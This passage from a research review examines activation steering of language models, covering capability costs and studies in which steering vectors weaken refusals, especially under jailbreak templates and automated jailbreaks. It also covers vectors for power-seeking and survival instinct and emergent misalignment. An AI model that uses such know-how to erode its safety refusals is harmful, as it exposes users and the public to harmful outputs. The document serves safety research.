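Cao and colleagues trained their vectors instead of taking a difference of averages. They adjusted each vector so that adding it made answers with the trait more likely and answers without it less likely, and subtracting it did the reverse. They did this for four traits of Llama-2-7B, including power-seeking and a survival instinct, and tested the steered model on 30 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. At strengths of 1 and −1 it scored between 45.4% and 46.0%, compared with 45.9% without steering. Chance could produce differences of that size on 1,710 questions.

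A steering strength of 1 is rather mild, though. It raised power-seeking from 1.67 to 2.38 on a scale from 1 to 4. When Cao and colleagues asked the model whether it would want to be president of the United States, its answer at a strength of 1 described a coveted position that demands sacrifices. At a strength of 2, it answered that it definitely would. They measured MMLU only at strengths of 1 and −1, so the unchanged scores come from different settings than the most striking changes in behaviour.

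Other researchers found small losses at similar strengths. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), the original work on averaged vectors found that steering Llama 2 at strengths of 1 and −1 lowered MMLU scores by a couple of points, and larger strengths made the writing worse. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* reports changes typically below 5% on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), vectors that changed how a model weighs moral considerations lowered scores on unrelated tests by one to three points as the strength grew. *YaPO* (2026), which steers models towards particular cultures, found MMLU scores close to the unsteered ones in every language it tested.

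All of these results come from short or multiple-choice answers, and a model can pick the right letter but still write a paragraph badly. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) scored open-ended replies across five categories of behaviour. Steering lowered average coherence to 49.3, compared with about 88 when a prompt asked for the same behaviour. Steered models often ignored the user's question and just displayed the trait.

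### Persona vectors and steering during training

In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. The developer describes the trait, and a language model writes the contrasting prompts. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) uses a version of this method with five pairs of prompts, and takes the usual difference of averages over all the words of the replies instead of at a single position.

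A developer can subtract the vector for an unwanted trait while the finished model runs, or add it only during fine-tuning, as in preventative steering. If the training data contain sycophantic answers, fine-tuning would normally push the weights towards sycophancy, because that makes the answers more probable. When the added vector already makes the model sycophantic, fine-tuning changes the weights less in that direction, and most of the sycophancy disappears once the vector is removed.

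Preventative steering could also reduce capability less than run-time steering does. Run-time steering gives the layers above the vector activations unlike those they received in training, even when the model is only recalling a date. Preventative steering applies the vector only during training, so the weights can adapt to it, and the finished model runs without it.

Chen and Arditi compared the two kinds of steering in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (2025). They took 1,000 facts from after Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's training cutoff, wrote each as 20 question-and-answer conversations, and fine-tuned the model on them. Accuracy on the new facts rose from about 6% to 93%, but the model also became more likely to invent answers to other questions. They then looked for the strength at which each kind of steering returned the hallucination score to its original level of about 20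 out of 100.

To achieve the same effect on the trait, run-time steering needed a strength of 2.0 and preventative steering needed 1.25. At those strengths, accuracy on the new facts fell to 37% with run-time steering and 79% with preventative steering. Run-time steering also lowered MMLU scores substantially, while preventative steering preserved them at every strength tested. Matching the two methods on their effect makes this a better comparison than most, but it covers only one model and one task. Preventative steering also still lowered accuracy by 14 points on the facts the fine-tuning was supposed to teach.

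Some of the drop to 37% may reflect suppressed rather than lost knowledge. Chen and Arditi argue that a new fact looks much like an invented one to the model, since both lie outside what it learned before. A vector that discourages invention could therefore also keep the model from stating facts it has only just learned. The fall in MMLU suggests that this isn't the whole explanation.

They also tried preventative steering on harmless medical data, where there was no bad trait to prevent. MMLU scores barely changed. Sycophancy and hallucination fell to about zero, below their starting levels, probably because training had adjusted the weights to counteract the vector and the adjustment remained after the vector was removed. This side effect was unintended, though welcome in this case.

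One reader objected that a figure in the original persona-vector paper shows a clear loss of capability. By an approximate reading of the plot, a steering strength of 1.0 reduced the trait "evil" from about 90% to 50% but also lowered the MMLU score from about 58% to 50%. Losing eight points to roughly halve a trait would not count as "little to none". Later experiments have not found a loss that large, but they don't settle the matter because none of them repeated the test of "evil" on data that teach the trait.

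The fullest later test is by Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned two Qwen models and a Llama model, of 7 to 14 billion parameters, on data that taught sycophancy or hallucination, and added the vector at one layer with 13 strengths from 0 to 3. MMLU varied by at most 2.1 points within any series, and coherence stayed level or rose slightly. (They also tested refusals, which did change.)

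The traits were harder to remove than in Chen and Arditi's experiment. Fine-tuning had raised them to between 89% and 100%. At the highest steering strength, hallucination was still at 70% or more on all three models, and sycophancy ranged from 27.9% on Llama to 76.4% on the larger Qwen. So preventative steering at one layer seems safe for capability at these strengths, but that may be partly because it didn't fully suppress the traits.

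### Feature steering and its losses

A developer can also pick a direction from a ready-made dictionary instead of writing contrasting prompts. Researchers build the dictionary by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions from a very large set. Many of these directions, called features, become active on a recognisable subject, such as a famous person or a type of computer code. Feature steering adds a fixed amount of one or more features to the model's activations.

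Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features, mostly related to social bias and politics, in the company's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, at steering strengths from −20 to 20. MMLU accuracy was highest between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range, sometimes until the model was unusable. Results were similar on PubMedQA, a test of medical knowledge. The range that preserved accuracy was the same for all 29 features.

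Steering within that range still changed behaviour a great deal. Increasing a feature for anti-abortion views made the model choose anti-abortion answers 50% more often. In this case, at least, the developer could get an effect large enough to matter without damaging the model. However, Anthropic estimated accuracy from ten answers per question, which left enough noise to hide a small loss.

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) reported much worse results in *Mind the Performance Gap*. They tested Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that automatically turns a request such as "be funny" into a set of feature edits. It generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds the features that distinguish them, and chooses a value for each feature. The team tried 14 requests on 171 MMLU questions and had the models reason in writing before answering.

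| Model | Condition | MMLU accuracy | Coherence (1 to 5) | Requested behaviour (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | unsteered | 64.1% | 4.57 | 2.78 |
| | prompt | 66.2% | 4.63 | 2.98 |
| | Auto Steer | 46.3% | 2.24 | 3.34 |
| Llama 70B | unsteered | 85.5% | 4.95 | 3.09 |
| | prompt | 86.9% | 4.95 | 3.11 |
| | Auto Steer | 73.4% | 3.89 | 3.57 |

In Sprejer and colleagues' main comparison, the small model scored 66% with prompting and 46% with steering, and the large model scored 87% and 73%. Compared with the unsteered models, steering lowered scores by about 18 and 12 points, still far more than any loss in the studies of persona vectors.

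Accuracy varied widely around the average. With "concise" or "diplomatic" the 8B model kept 60.8% accuracy, but with "humorous" it fell to 32.2% and with "educational" to 24.7%, about the level of guessing. Sprejer and colleagues marked an answer wrong if the model left out the tag that should precede it, and incoherent replies often lacked the tag. As with the refusals that lowered MMLU scores after safety training, a low score here doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, but it does show that the steered model can't use it.

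They tested only the vendor's default strength, and say that a lower one might have done less harm. The result is a good reason to be cautious about using such a tool at its default strength, but it can't show that feature steering has to do this much harm, and Anthropic's results suggest that it doesn't.

### How the damage grows with strength

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out mathematically why a little steering should cost so little. They measure performance by cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives high probability to the words that actually come next in ordinary text. For a small strength α, they prove that

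increase in cross-entropy ≈ ½Vα²

where V measures how unevenly the vector changes the odds of the possible next words. If it raised every word's odds by the same factor, the probabilities would stay the same and V would be zero.

The increase in cross-entropy has no linear term in α because training has already brought the cross-entropy to its minimum. A small step in any direction therefore raises it very little, and doubling a small α makes the damage about four times as large. The probability of the desired trait, by contrast, starts to rise as soon as α does, so a developer can get a useful part of the effect before the damage becomes noticeable.

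At very high strengths, the vector overwhelms everything else in the activation. The output stops depending on the prompt, so the cross-entropy levels off. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found both the valley and this plateau in eleven language models tested on a million tokens of web text.

The proof applies to a simplified model that has learned its data perfectly, and the square law holds only when the steering strength is near zero. A developer can't use the proof to find where the safe range ends. A strength of 5 in Anthropic's units also has no fixed relation to a strength of 2 in Cao and colleagues'.

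The theorem also implies that any steering makes the model slightly worse on average, although scores on individual tests can still improve. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that some weak steering raised scores on tests unrelated to its target, and that steering in the opposite direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss. But for most of the methods they tested, a stronger effect on the target came with more side effects.

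### Layer and direction

The damage from steering depends on the layer as well as the strength. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, steered Llama-3.3-70B towards compassion after a system prompt had told it to be dismissive. Adding a fixed vector worked best at layer 29 of 80, but beyond layer 30, high strengths severely damaged coherence. A developer who used the same strength at a slightly later layer could therefore get a much worse model.

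The number of layers steered probably matters too. Chen and Arditi steered all layers at once, which may partly explain why their run-time steering did so much harm. When Tang and colleagues steered a single layer at run time, coherence stayed above 89% in five of six combinations of model and trait. In the sixth, hallucination on Llama, it fell to 40%. But Tang and colleagues steered the original models, which had much less of the trait to remove, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

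Yang and colleagues made the widest comparison of ways to find a direction. They tested 23 methods on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using up to 500 concepts, and included prompting and adapters. The table shows some of their results for the 2B model on English prompts, with each method at the strength that gave it the best overall score. All three measures run from 0 to 2.

| Method | What it does | Gain in target concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
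|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | adds a written instruction | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoRA | trains an adapter | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| LoReFT | trains a low-rank change to the activations | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| A-PSR | trains a direction and varies its strength by token | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| SSV | trains a single vector | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| DiffMean | takes the difference of two averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

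DiffMean, the standard method for alignment edits, lost almost as much fluency as it gained in the target concept, while LoReFT gained nearly four times as much with very little loss of fluency. Yang and colleagues suggest that training helps because it adjusts the vector based on its effect on the model's output, whereas a difference of averages only describes the activations. But SSV is also a trained vector, and it lost more fluency than DiffMean in absolute terms, so training the direction helps in general but isn't enough by itself.

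No steering method, on either model, produced a stronger effect than the better of the two prompting methods without also causing more side effects overall. This is a serious practical objection to steering, though the concepts tested came from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary and are more varied than the traits developers usually want to change. Working an arbitrary topic into every answer is probably harder for a model than being a little more honest.

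### Steering only the tokens that need it

Uniform steering also pushes activations that were fine to begin with. Herbster and colleagues tested whether this causes the damage by using the same direction in different ways. Their models were Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B, and the traits were honesty and compassion. As in the formula for removing a direction, let ρ = v̂ · h be the amount of the trait in a token's activation. One of their methods applies the rule

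h' = h + (s − ρ)v̂ if ρ < m, and h' = h otherwise

where m is a boundary between activations with and without the trait, and s is a target typical of activations that have it. Tokens above the boundary pass through unchanged. A second method reflects low activations across the boundary, so that those just below it hardly move.

All the methods largely restored the trait. Adding a fixed vector lowered scores on MMLU and on two tests of open-ended answers, even at the settings Herbster and colleagues chose for good coherence. It also made the model repeat itself more over long conversations. The reflection method preserved capability best.

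The first method failed in one case, on Llama, where activations from ordinary questions lay near or below the boundary for honesty. The rule therefore moved them a long way towards the target, and capability fell. Selective steering protects a model's capabilities only if the boundary separates the tokens that need correction from those that don't.

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, uses a similar rule. The researchers had models play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and averaged the activations for each. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the model's average activation as its usual self and its average across these roles. Their method, activation capping, sets a floor along this axis to limit how far an activation can move from the assistant end. In the formula above, s and m both equal the floor, so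 the method raises any activation below the floor exactly to it.

They set the floor at the 25th percentile of the values in their role data and applied it in layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Harmful answers to jailbreaks that assign the model a new persona fell by nearly 60%. Scores on instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not get worse, and a few improved slightly at some settings. Capping eight or sixteen layers at every token is probably less risky than steering them uniformly, because most ordinary activations should already lie above the floor and so stay unchanged.

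Lu and colleagues chose the best setting using these same benchmarks, so the result is somewhat optimistic. The floor may also fail in other languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that thresholds calibrated in English do not transfer. In a language whose ordinary replies fall below the English floor, capping would constantly alter the model's activations on normal text, much as uniform steering does.

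The supporters' claim about knowledge holds if the steering strength is well inside the safe range, the layer is suitable, and preferably a rule leaves normal activations unchanged. A developer can check all of these conditions. There is less evidence about reasoning, because so many of these studies relied on MMLU. Lu and colleagues tested mathematics on 1,000 problems from GSM8K. *Chain of Risk* (2026) steered reasoning models towards safety by adding the vector once, as the model read the prompt. A 7B DeepSeek model did best, keeping 97.7% of its average accuracy on GSM8K, MMLU and BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, while two other models lost more. Adding the vector repeatedly could make the 7B model produce degenerate text. GSM8K is much easier than AIME and GPQA, where full refusal training lowered scores so much, so it remains uncertain whether a steered model can still solve the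 hardest problems it could solve before.

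## The case that steering weakens refusals it was not meant to touch

A steering vector can change which requests a model refuses without changing its exam scores. Since 2025, several groups have found this, sometimes with vectors for traits that have no obvious connection to safety. Refusals tend to weaken slightly when someone asks a harmful question directly and much more when they use a jailbreak.

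### Three checks on a steered model

When a developer steers a model away from over-refusal, Goyal and Daumé would check three things. The first, general specificity, is whether unrelated abilities such as fluency, knowledge and arithmetic survive. The second, control specificity, is whether the model still refuses plain harmful requests, the behaviour closest to the one the developer wants to change. The third, robust specificity, is whether it still refuses harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak.

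They built each vector from 256 examples split into two sets. The first paired harmless requests, including alarming-looking ones, with helpful answers, and the second paired alarming-looking requests with refusals. To protect genuine refusals, they also added harmful requests with refusals to the first set. They then used separate examples to pick the steering strength that gave the widest gap between how often the model answered alarming but harmless requests and how often it answered harmful ones. This procedure favours safety, but only for plain requests.

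The researchers tested the usual difference of averages, a linear probe (the direction along which a simple classifier separates the examples), and two trained vectors, SSV and ReFT-r1. A fifth method, partial orthogonalisation, takes a direction for false refusals, subtracts some of its overlap with genuine refusal, and removes the remaining direction from the activations. For the jailbreak test, they put each of 25 published jailbreak texts before each of 100 harmful requests, making 2,500 prompts. Another model, Llama Guard 2, scored the replies for harm.

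The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B. The first row gives the unsteered scores, and the other rows give absolute changes from them. OR-Bench is a set of harmless requests that models often refuse, and a safety score of 1 means no harmful replies.

| Method | OR-Bench requests answered | MMLU | GSM8K | Safety, plain requests | Safety, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
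| Difference of averages | +0.15 | −0.07 | +0.05 | −0.04 | −0.28 |
| Linear probe | +0.32 | 0.00 | +0.02 | −0.10 | −0.30 |
| SSV | −0.21 | −0.08 | +0.03 | +0.01 | −0.19 |
| ReFT-r1 | +0.05 | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.03 | −0.23 |
| Partial orthogonalisation | +0.57 | −0.01 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.25 |

The loss of safety showed up mainly under jailbreaks, where the score fell from 0.55 to between 0.25 and 0.36. (Goyal and Daumé report drops of 35% to 55%, which are relative to the starting value.) A developer who hadn't tested jailbreaks would have seen little cause for concern. None of the changes on MMLU or GSM8K was statistically significant, and on plain harmful requests only the linear probe's loss was. With partial orthogonalisation, the model answered every OR-Bench request and lost only 0.03 in safety on plain harmful requests. SSV lost the least safety under jailbreaks, but it also made the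 model refuse more of OR-Bench's harmless requests, so it largely failed at its task.

Llama-3.1-8B lost the most, but the other three models also declined. Qwen-7B and Gemma-2B both started at 0.60 under jailbreaks and lost at most 0.18 and 0.16, respectively. Llama-3B started at 0.92 and lost between 0.08 and 0.15.

Adding refusals of harmful requests to the training examples did little to prevent this. On Llama-3.1-8B, the difference of averages lost 0.28 under jailbreaks with or without those refusals, evidently because the added requests were plain and jailbreaks disguise theirs.

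Goyal and Daumé found the same pattern in an experiment unrelated to refusal. They steered models to answer from a supplied passage when it conflicted with what the models had learned in training. On Llama-3.1-8B, the share of answers that followed the passage rose from 0.35 to between 0.52 and 0.57, and accuracy without any passage fell by at most 0.06. But when the supplied passage was on a related topic and didn't answer the question, accuracy fell from 0.46 to between 0.21 and 0.25. The vector had made the model rely on passages in general, including useless ones.

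One could object that the over-refusal result is barely a side effect. A vector against over-refusal pushes the model towards compliance, so it isn't very surprising that the model also complies with more jailbroken requests. A better test would use a vector unrelated to refusal.

### A vector for JSON

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested a setting in which a company steers its own model to make it more useful and attackers can only send it prompts. They built two steering vectors from harmless data and tried them on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B.

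The compliance vector came from 100 everyday instructions, each paired with the start of a refusal and the start of a helpful answer. It cut Gemma's refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%. The other vector made models answer in JSON, a text format that programs can read. To find it, Xiong and colleagues ran 400 requests with and without an instruction to use JSON and averaged the difference in activations. At each token, they then set the activations' component along this direction to its average over the prompts that asked for JSON. This raised the share of Llama-2's answers that were valid JSON from 61% to 74%.

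Steering a model toward JSON output is a cleaner test than steering it toward compliance. A compliance vector is meant to reduce refusals of harmless requests, and the damage is that it also reduces refusals of harmful ones. A developer who steers for JSON doesn't intend to change what the model will discuss, so any drop in refusals is a side effect.

Xiong and colleagues sent each model the 400 text requests of HarmBench. On the plain requests, with no jailbreak, the compliance vector raised Llama-3's attack success rate from 2% to 38.5%. The JSON vector raised Llama-2's from zero to 11.5%, or 46 requests, which is too many to attribute to chance.

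Xiong and colleagues then ran an automated jailbreak in which a second model keeps rewriting the request in response to the target's replies. It succeeded 77% of the time against unsteered Llama-2, 88.75% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector. They tried two other automated jailbreaks, both weaker, on only 50 requests. The JSON vector raised one success rate from 10% to 14% and the other from 20% to 26%, but this is thin evidence because the increases amount to two and three requests. The compliance vector raised the same rates to 20% and 34%.

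### Traits that weaken refusals and traits that strengthen them

Vectors that steer toward targets other than JSON can make refusals more or less common. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* tests vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers built the vectors from pairs of multiple-choice answers and tested each at strengths between −1.5 and 1.5. They used 100 harmful requests, both on their own and inside two simple jailbreak templates. One template forbids apologies and other typical refusal phrases, and the other makes the model begin its reply with a set sentence.

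Depending on the trait, steering raised the attack success rate by as much as 57 points or lowered it by as much as 50. The changes were typically below 15 points on plain requests and often above 30 when the request used a template.

Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally made jailbreak attacks more successful, as one might expect of a more obliging model. But a vector for coordinating with other AI systems made models harder to jailbreak, and so did one for opposing LGBTQ rights. A developer who judged the risk by the name of the trait would often have guessed wrong.

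Li and Kasneci (2026), two of the same researchers, followed this up with stronger attacks in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* They used vectors for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness, and tested them on plain requests and six kinds of jailbreak. The table gives attack success rates at a steering strength of 1. The average covers all traits and attacks, and the worst case is the most damaging combination.

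| Model | Average, unsteered | Average, steered | Worst case, unsteered | Worst case, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 43.5% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 20.6% | 59.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 4.7% | 51.2% |

Li and Kasneci chose these traits because they were the easiest to steer, so the averages probably overstate the effect of a typical vector. The worst cases matter more to a developer than the averages, since an attacker can try many jailbreaks and keep the one that works. In the worst cases, the safest of the three models lost most of its advantage.

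### Effects beyond refusal

Refusal is one of several behaviours that steering can disturb. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, measured seven areas of behaviour with 17 datasets, on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They used five steering methods to make models answer harmful requests, to reduce hallucination and to reduce bias. To measure the side effects, which they call entanglement, they compared scores on every dataset outside the target area:

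entanglement = √(average of (score after steering − score before)²)

Squaring the differences stops gains on one dataset from cancelling losses on another. Reasoning, tested with GPQA and a set of easier science questions, changed by less than 2% in every case. Social behaviours, such as flattering users or trying to prolong the conversation, changed much more, and so did moral and political judgments. The most affected area changed by over 10% on Llama and by around 5% on the other two models.

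Siu and colleagues also report that social behaviours got worse by as much as 76%. That is the largest drop among many comparisons, whereas the 2% for reasoning is an average, so it is fairer to compare 2% for reasoning with 5 to 10% for social behaviours. The difference is still clear, and it is consistent with Ong and colleagues' finding that steering one behaviour shifted dozens of others.

Some of the entanglement came from vectors designed to break refusals. The hallucination vectors are closer to what a well-meaning developer would use. One set was meant to stop models from contradicting the text they were given. On Llama, these vectors partly jailbroke the model and made it more biased, even when Siu and colleagues applied them only to prompts that seemed to need them. They also shifted the models' political opinions, to the left on Gemma and to the right on Llama. A developer could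 learn about these side effects only by measuring them on the particular model.

### Directions with no chosen meaning, and directions with a bad origin

Steering may weaken refusals even when the direction represents no trait. Xiong and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which both random directions and features from sparse autoencoders weakened refusals. If that holds widely, some of the damage comes from pushing the activations in any direction.

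The effect of steering also depends on where the vector comes from. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, and used the average change in activations as a steering vector. When they added the vector to the original models, all six gave more harmful answers on subjects unrelated to code. Vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code had no comparable effect, and the researchers conclude that steering is not unsafe in itself.

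This seems to conflict with the results for random directions, because if steering in any direction can break refusals, the secure-code vectors should have broken some too. But the two findings may not conflict, since the experiments used different models, layers and strengths, and Cao, Lou and colleagues counted only harmful answers that were also coherent. Few developers would accidentally use a vector from a model trained on bad data, so the experiment is better evidence of how far a vector can spread a narrow fault than of what ordinary steering does.

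### Why steering might break refusals

Researchers have proposed several causes, and the evidence for each has gaps.

Xiong and colleagues point to the start of the reply. A model writes one token at a time, and each depends on those before it, so

P(reply) = P(first few tokens) × P(the rest, given those tokens)

Safety training seems to act mostly on the first factor. A model usually goes on to refuse if it begins with an apology, and to help if it begins with "Sure". So if steering makes the apology less likely, it also makes refusal less likely. This would explain the JSON result, because a reply that opens with a bracket doesn't open with an apology.

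To test the idea, Xiong and colleagues took 125 harmful replies written by another model and compared the steered model's probabilities with the original's at every token. They used KL divergence, a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ. The difference was largest over the first few tokens and then settled down. This fits their explanation, but it also fits most others, because anything that weakens refusals should produce a difference at the start. The original model would almost certainly have refused at the first token, but once a harmful answer is under way, both models continue it.

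A second explanation concerns how the model represents the request. Xiong and colleagues found that a simple classifier could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones by their activations. Suppose the model decides to refuse when a score w · h is high enough, where h is the activation and w is the direction that marks harm. After steering, the score becomes

w · (h + αv) = w · h + α(w · v)

If w · v is negative, adding v lowers every request's harmfulness score, and some requests that were above the refusal threshold fall below it. This can happen whatever v was meant to do.

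Xiong and colleagues used t-SNE to plot late-layer activations in two dimensions and drew a line between harmful and harmless prompts. After steering, 60.8% of harmful prompts fell on the harmless side with the compliance vector and 58.2% with the JSON vector. These percentages are rough because t-SNE keeps similar points together but distorts larger distances. Attack success rates on plain requests were much lower, at 38.5% and 11.5%, so crossing the line can't be enough to produce a harmful answer.

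Goyal and Daumé give a similar explanation for why jailbreaks succeed so much more often than plain harmful requests. In Qwen-7B's activations, harmful requests with a jailbreak text in front lay close to harmless ones, so a vector that increases compliance with harmless requests also increases compliance with these. Plain harmful requests start further away, and the model still refuses most of them after the same shift. This would also explain why adding plain refusals to the training examples didn't help. However, the evidence is again a two-dimensional plot, and they did not test whether moving the activations back restored refusals.

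### Overlap with the refusal direction

A third explanation, which is more specific and has had harder tests, is that steering vectors overlap with the model's refusal direction. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* compares each vector with that direction, found with Arditi and colleagues' method. Attacks succeeded more often when the vector pointed partly against the refusal direction and less often when it pointed partly along it. Cosine similarity with the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in the vectors' effects on the attack success rate in five of the six models, but 2% in the smallest, Qwen 3B. These figures come from the template that sets the opening sentence, where the pattern was clearest.

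If the overlap caused the damage, removing it should repair the vector. When the researchers subtracted each vector's component along the refusal direction, the average change in attack success shrank by only about 15% to 25% for models above 3B. On Qwen 14B with the same template, for example, it fell from 20.6 points to 17.4. Li and Kasneci tried the same correction against their wider range of jailbreaks. It lowered the average attack success rate from 35.0% to 33.6% on Qwen2.5-7B, from 26.8% to 18.8% on Qwen2.5-14B and from 12.5% to 10.8% on Llama-3.1-8B.

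So the overlap, at least as measured along a single refusal direction, predicts the damage well but causes only a small part of it. Refusal may involve several directions, and a vector with no component along this one could still act on the others. Later layers could also recreate the component after the developer removes it. Li and Kasneci had much more success when they used optimisation to find a direction to remove, which suggests that the damaging part of a vector can be separated from the rest but isn't the standard refusal direction.

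If a steering vector weakened refusals because it pointed against the refusal direction, reversing it should strengthen them. It usually did on the two Qwen models. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, one automated jailbreak's success rate rose by 29.9 points at a strength of 1.5 and by 23.6 points at −1.5. Something besides the sign of the vector's overlap with the refusal direction must therefore affect refusals, as the results for random directions also suggest.

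### Refusals that the model computes but doesn't express

In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards a compliant persona at layer 20. Llama's refusal rate on StrongREJECT prompts fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, and Qwen's from 69.0% to 31.9%. Zhong and Li argue that the model still computes that it should refuse, but that the persona stops the later layers from turning this into a refusal.

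Part of their evidence is that adding the refusal direction at layers 22 and 24 raised Llama's refusal rate to 65.5%, while adding it at layer 14 didn't bring refusals back. They also removed the persona direction from the activations. The informative test was at layer 22, where the layers after the steering had already had some chance to respond to it. Removing the persona direction there restored refusals to 85.9%, while removing a random direction left them at 1.6%. Removing the persona direction at layer 20 restored refusals to 96.8%, but this proves little because the removal comes immediately after the steering at that layer and mostly cancels it. Removal at layer 18 had no effect, as expected, because the steering had not yet happened.

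Zhong and Li may be too quick to reject overlap between the persona and refusal directions as the explanation. They reject it because the cosine similarity was only −0.18 on Llama and −0.28 on Qwen, but even −0.18 is more than ten times the magnitude typical of two random directions in a space of this size. A strong push along the persona direction would therefore move the activation noticeably against refusal. Compliance is also a poor choice of persona here, for the same reason that a compliance vector is a poor test of side effects. The late-layer account would be more convincing if it held for a persona unrelated to obedience.

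### Small and older models

Defenders of steering can reply that these models are small or old. Goyal and Daumé tested models only up to 8 billion parameters because they lacked computing power, and Xiong and colleagues' three models date from 2023 and 2024. A larger model with more thorough safety training might lose fewer of its refusals when steered.

The best evidence on model size comes from the four Qwen2.5 models in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. The table shows how many points steering moved the attack success rate, up or down, averaged over traits and steering strengths.

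| Model size | Plain requests | Template that sets the opening | Template that forbids refusal phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 3.65 | 1.43 | 3.34 |
| 7B | 2.87 | 13.45 | 8.21 |
| 14B | 3.33 | 20.64 | 15.56 |
| 32B | 2.21 | 12.74 | 17.85 |

Model size made little difference on plain requests. With the jailbreak templates, the three larger models were far more sensitive to steering than the smallest, although with one template the 32B model moved less than the 14B. The researchers' claim that the effect grows with size is therefore true only under jailbreaks, and only roughly. None of these results suggest that the effect disappears in larger models. Cao, Lou and colleagues also tested the more recent Qwen3.5-27B, which was at least as vulnerable to their vectors as the smaller models in its family.

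None of these studies includes a leading commercial model, because steering requires access to the model's activations. The companies with that access could run the same tests. Their models may also have defences that a steering vector doesn't affect, such as separate filters on inputs and outputs.

### Strengths that the experimenter chose

A sceptic can also fairly object to some of the numbers, because researchers who look for damage will find it by turning up the steering strength. Zhong and Li steered Llama so hard that 56% of its replies were degenerate (incoherent or only partly responsive), while 42% were real compliance. Their 1.6% refusal rate therefore exaggerates how much usable harmful text the model produced. The 57-point rise in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* is likewise the largest among many traits, models and templates.

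In Li and Kasneci's results, the damage grew with steering strength. On Qwen2.5-14B, the success rate of one automated jailbreak rose by 10.2 points at a strength of 0.5, by 36.7 at 1.0 and by 47.7 at 1.5. For plain requests, the rises were 0.6, 1.4 and 5.2 points. Llama-3.1-8B hardly changed at 0.5 under most of the attacks. Lowering the strength therefore helps, but how low it must be depends on the model, and a developer who tested only plain requests would not see when it was too high.

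The complaint doesn't apply to Goyal and Daumé. They chose steering strengths at which the model still refused plain harmful requests and mostly kept its capability scores, so the strengths were safe by the usual standards. The model still became less resistant to jailbreaks at those strengths. They might have found a safer strength if they had also tested jailbreaks when choosing it, but they warn that such tuning may not carry over to jailbreaks nobody has seen yet.

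### Edits that make a model safer

Steering does not always weaken refusals, and many vectors improve safety. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, vectors for several traits lowered attack success, and reversing a harmful vector often did too. This is less reassuring for a developer, who picks a vector for its intended effect and gets whatever change in refusals comes with it. The improvement can also have drawbacks. The vector for opposing LGBTQ rights made the Qwen models harder to jailbreak, but it also sharply increased their refusals of harmless requests.

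The most striking improvements come from preventative steering. When Tang and colleagues fine-tuned models on data that taught hallucination, adding the hallucination vector during training at the highest strength cut attack success on HarmBench from 61.0% to 22.0% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 72.3% to 4.4% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 91.2% to 6.3% on Qwen2.5-14B. Most of the drop came at strengths of 1.25 or less, which only slightly reduced the hallucination the vector was meant to prevent.

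The high starting values, however, suggest that the hallucination data had badly damaged refusals. The same three models had attack success rates of only 8%, 20% and 48% after fine-tuning on data that taught sycophancy. Much of the vector's effect may therefore have been to prevent that damage. Tang and colleagues report no safety scores for the models before fine-tuning, so we can't tell whether any of them ended up safer than it began. Steering made little difference on HarmBench with the sycophancy data, where there was less damage to prevent. Attack success fell from 20% to 14% on Qwen2.5-7B, stayed at 48% on Qwen2.5-14B and rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on Llama.

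## The case that training data and distance moved matter more than rank

Tang and colleagues' three models answered far more harmful requests after fine-tuning on data that taught hallucination than on data that taught sycophancy. The fine-tuning method was nearly the same in both cases, so most of the difference must have come from the training examples.

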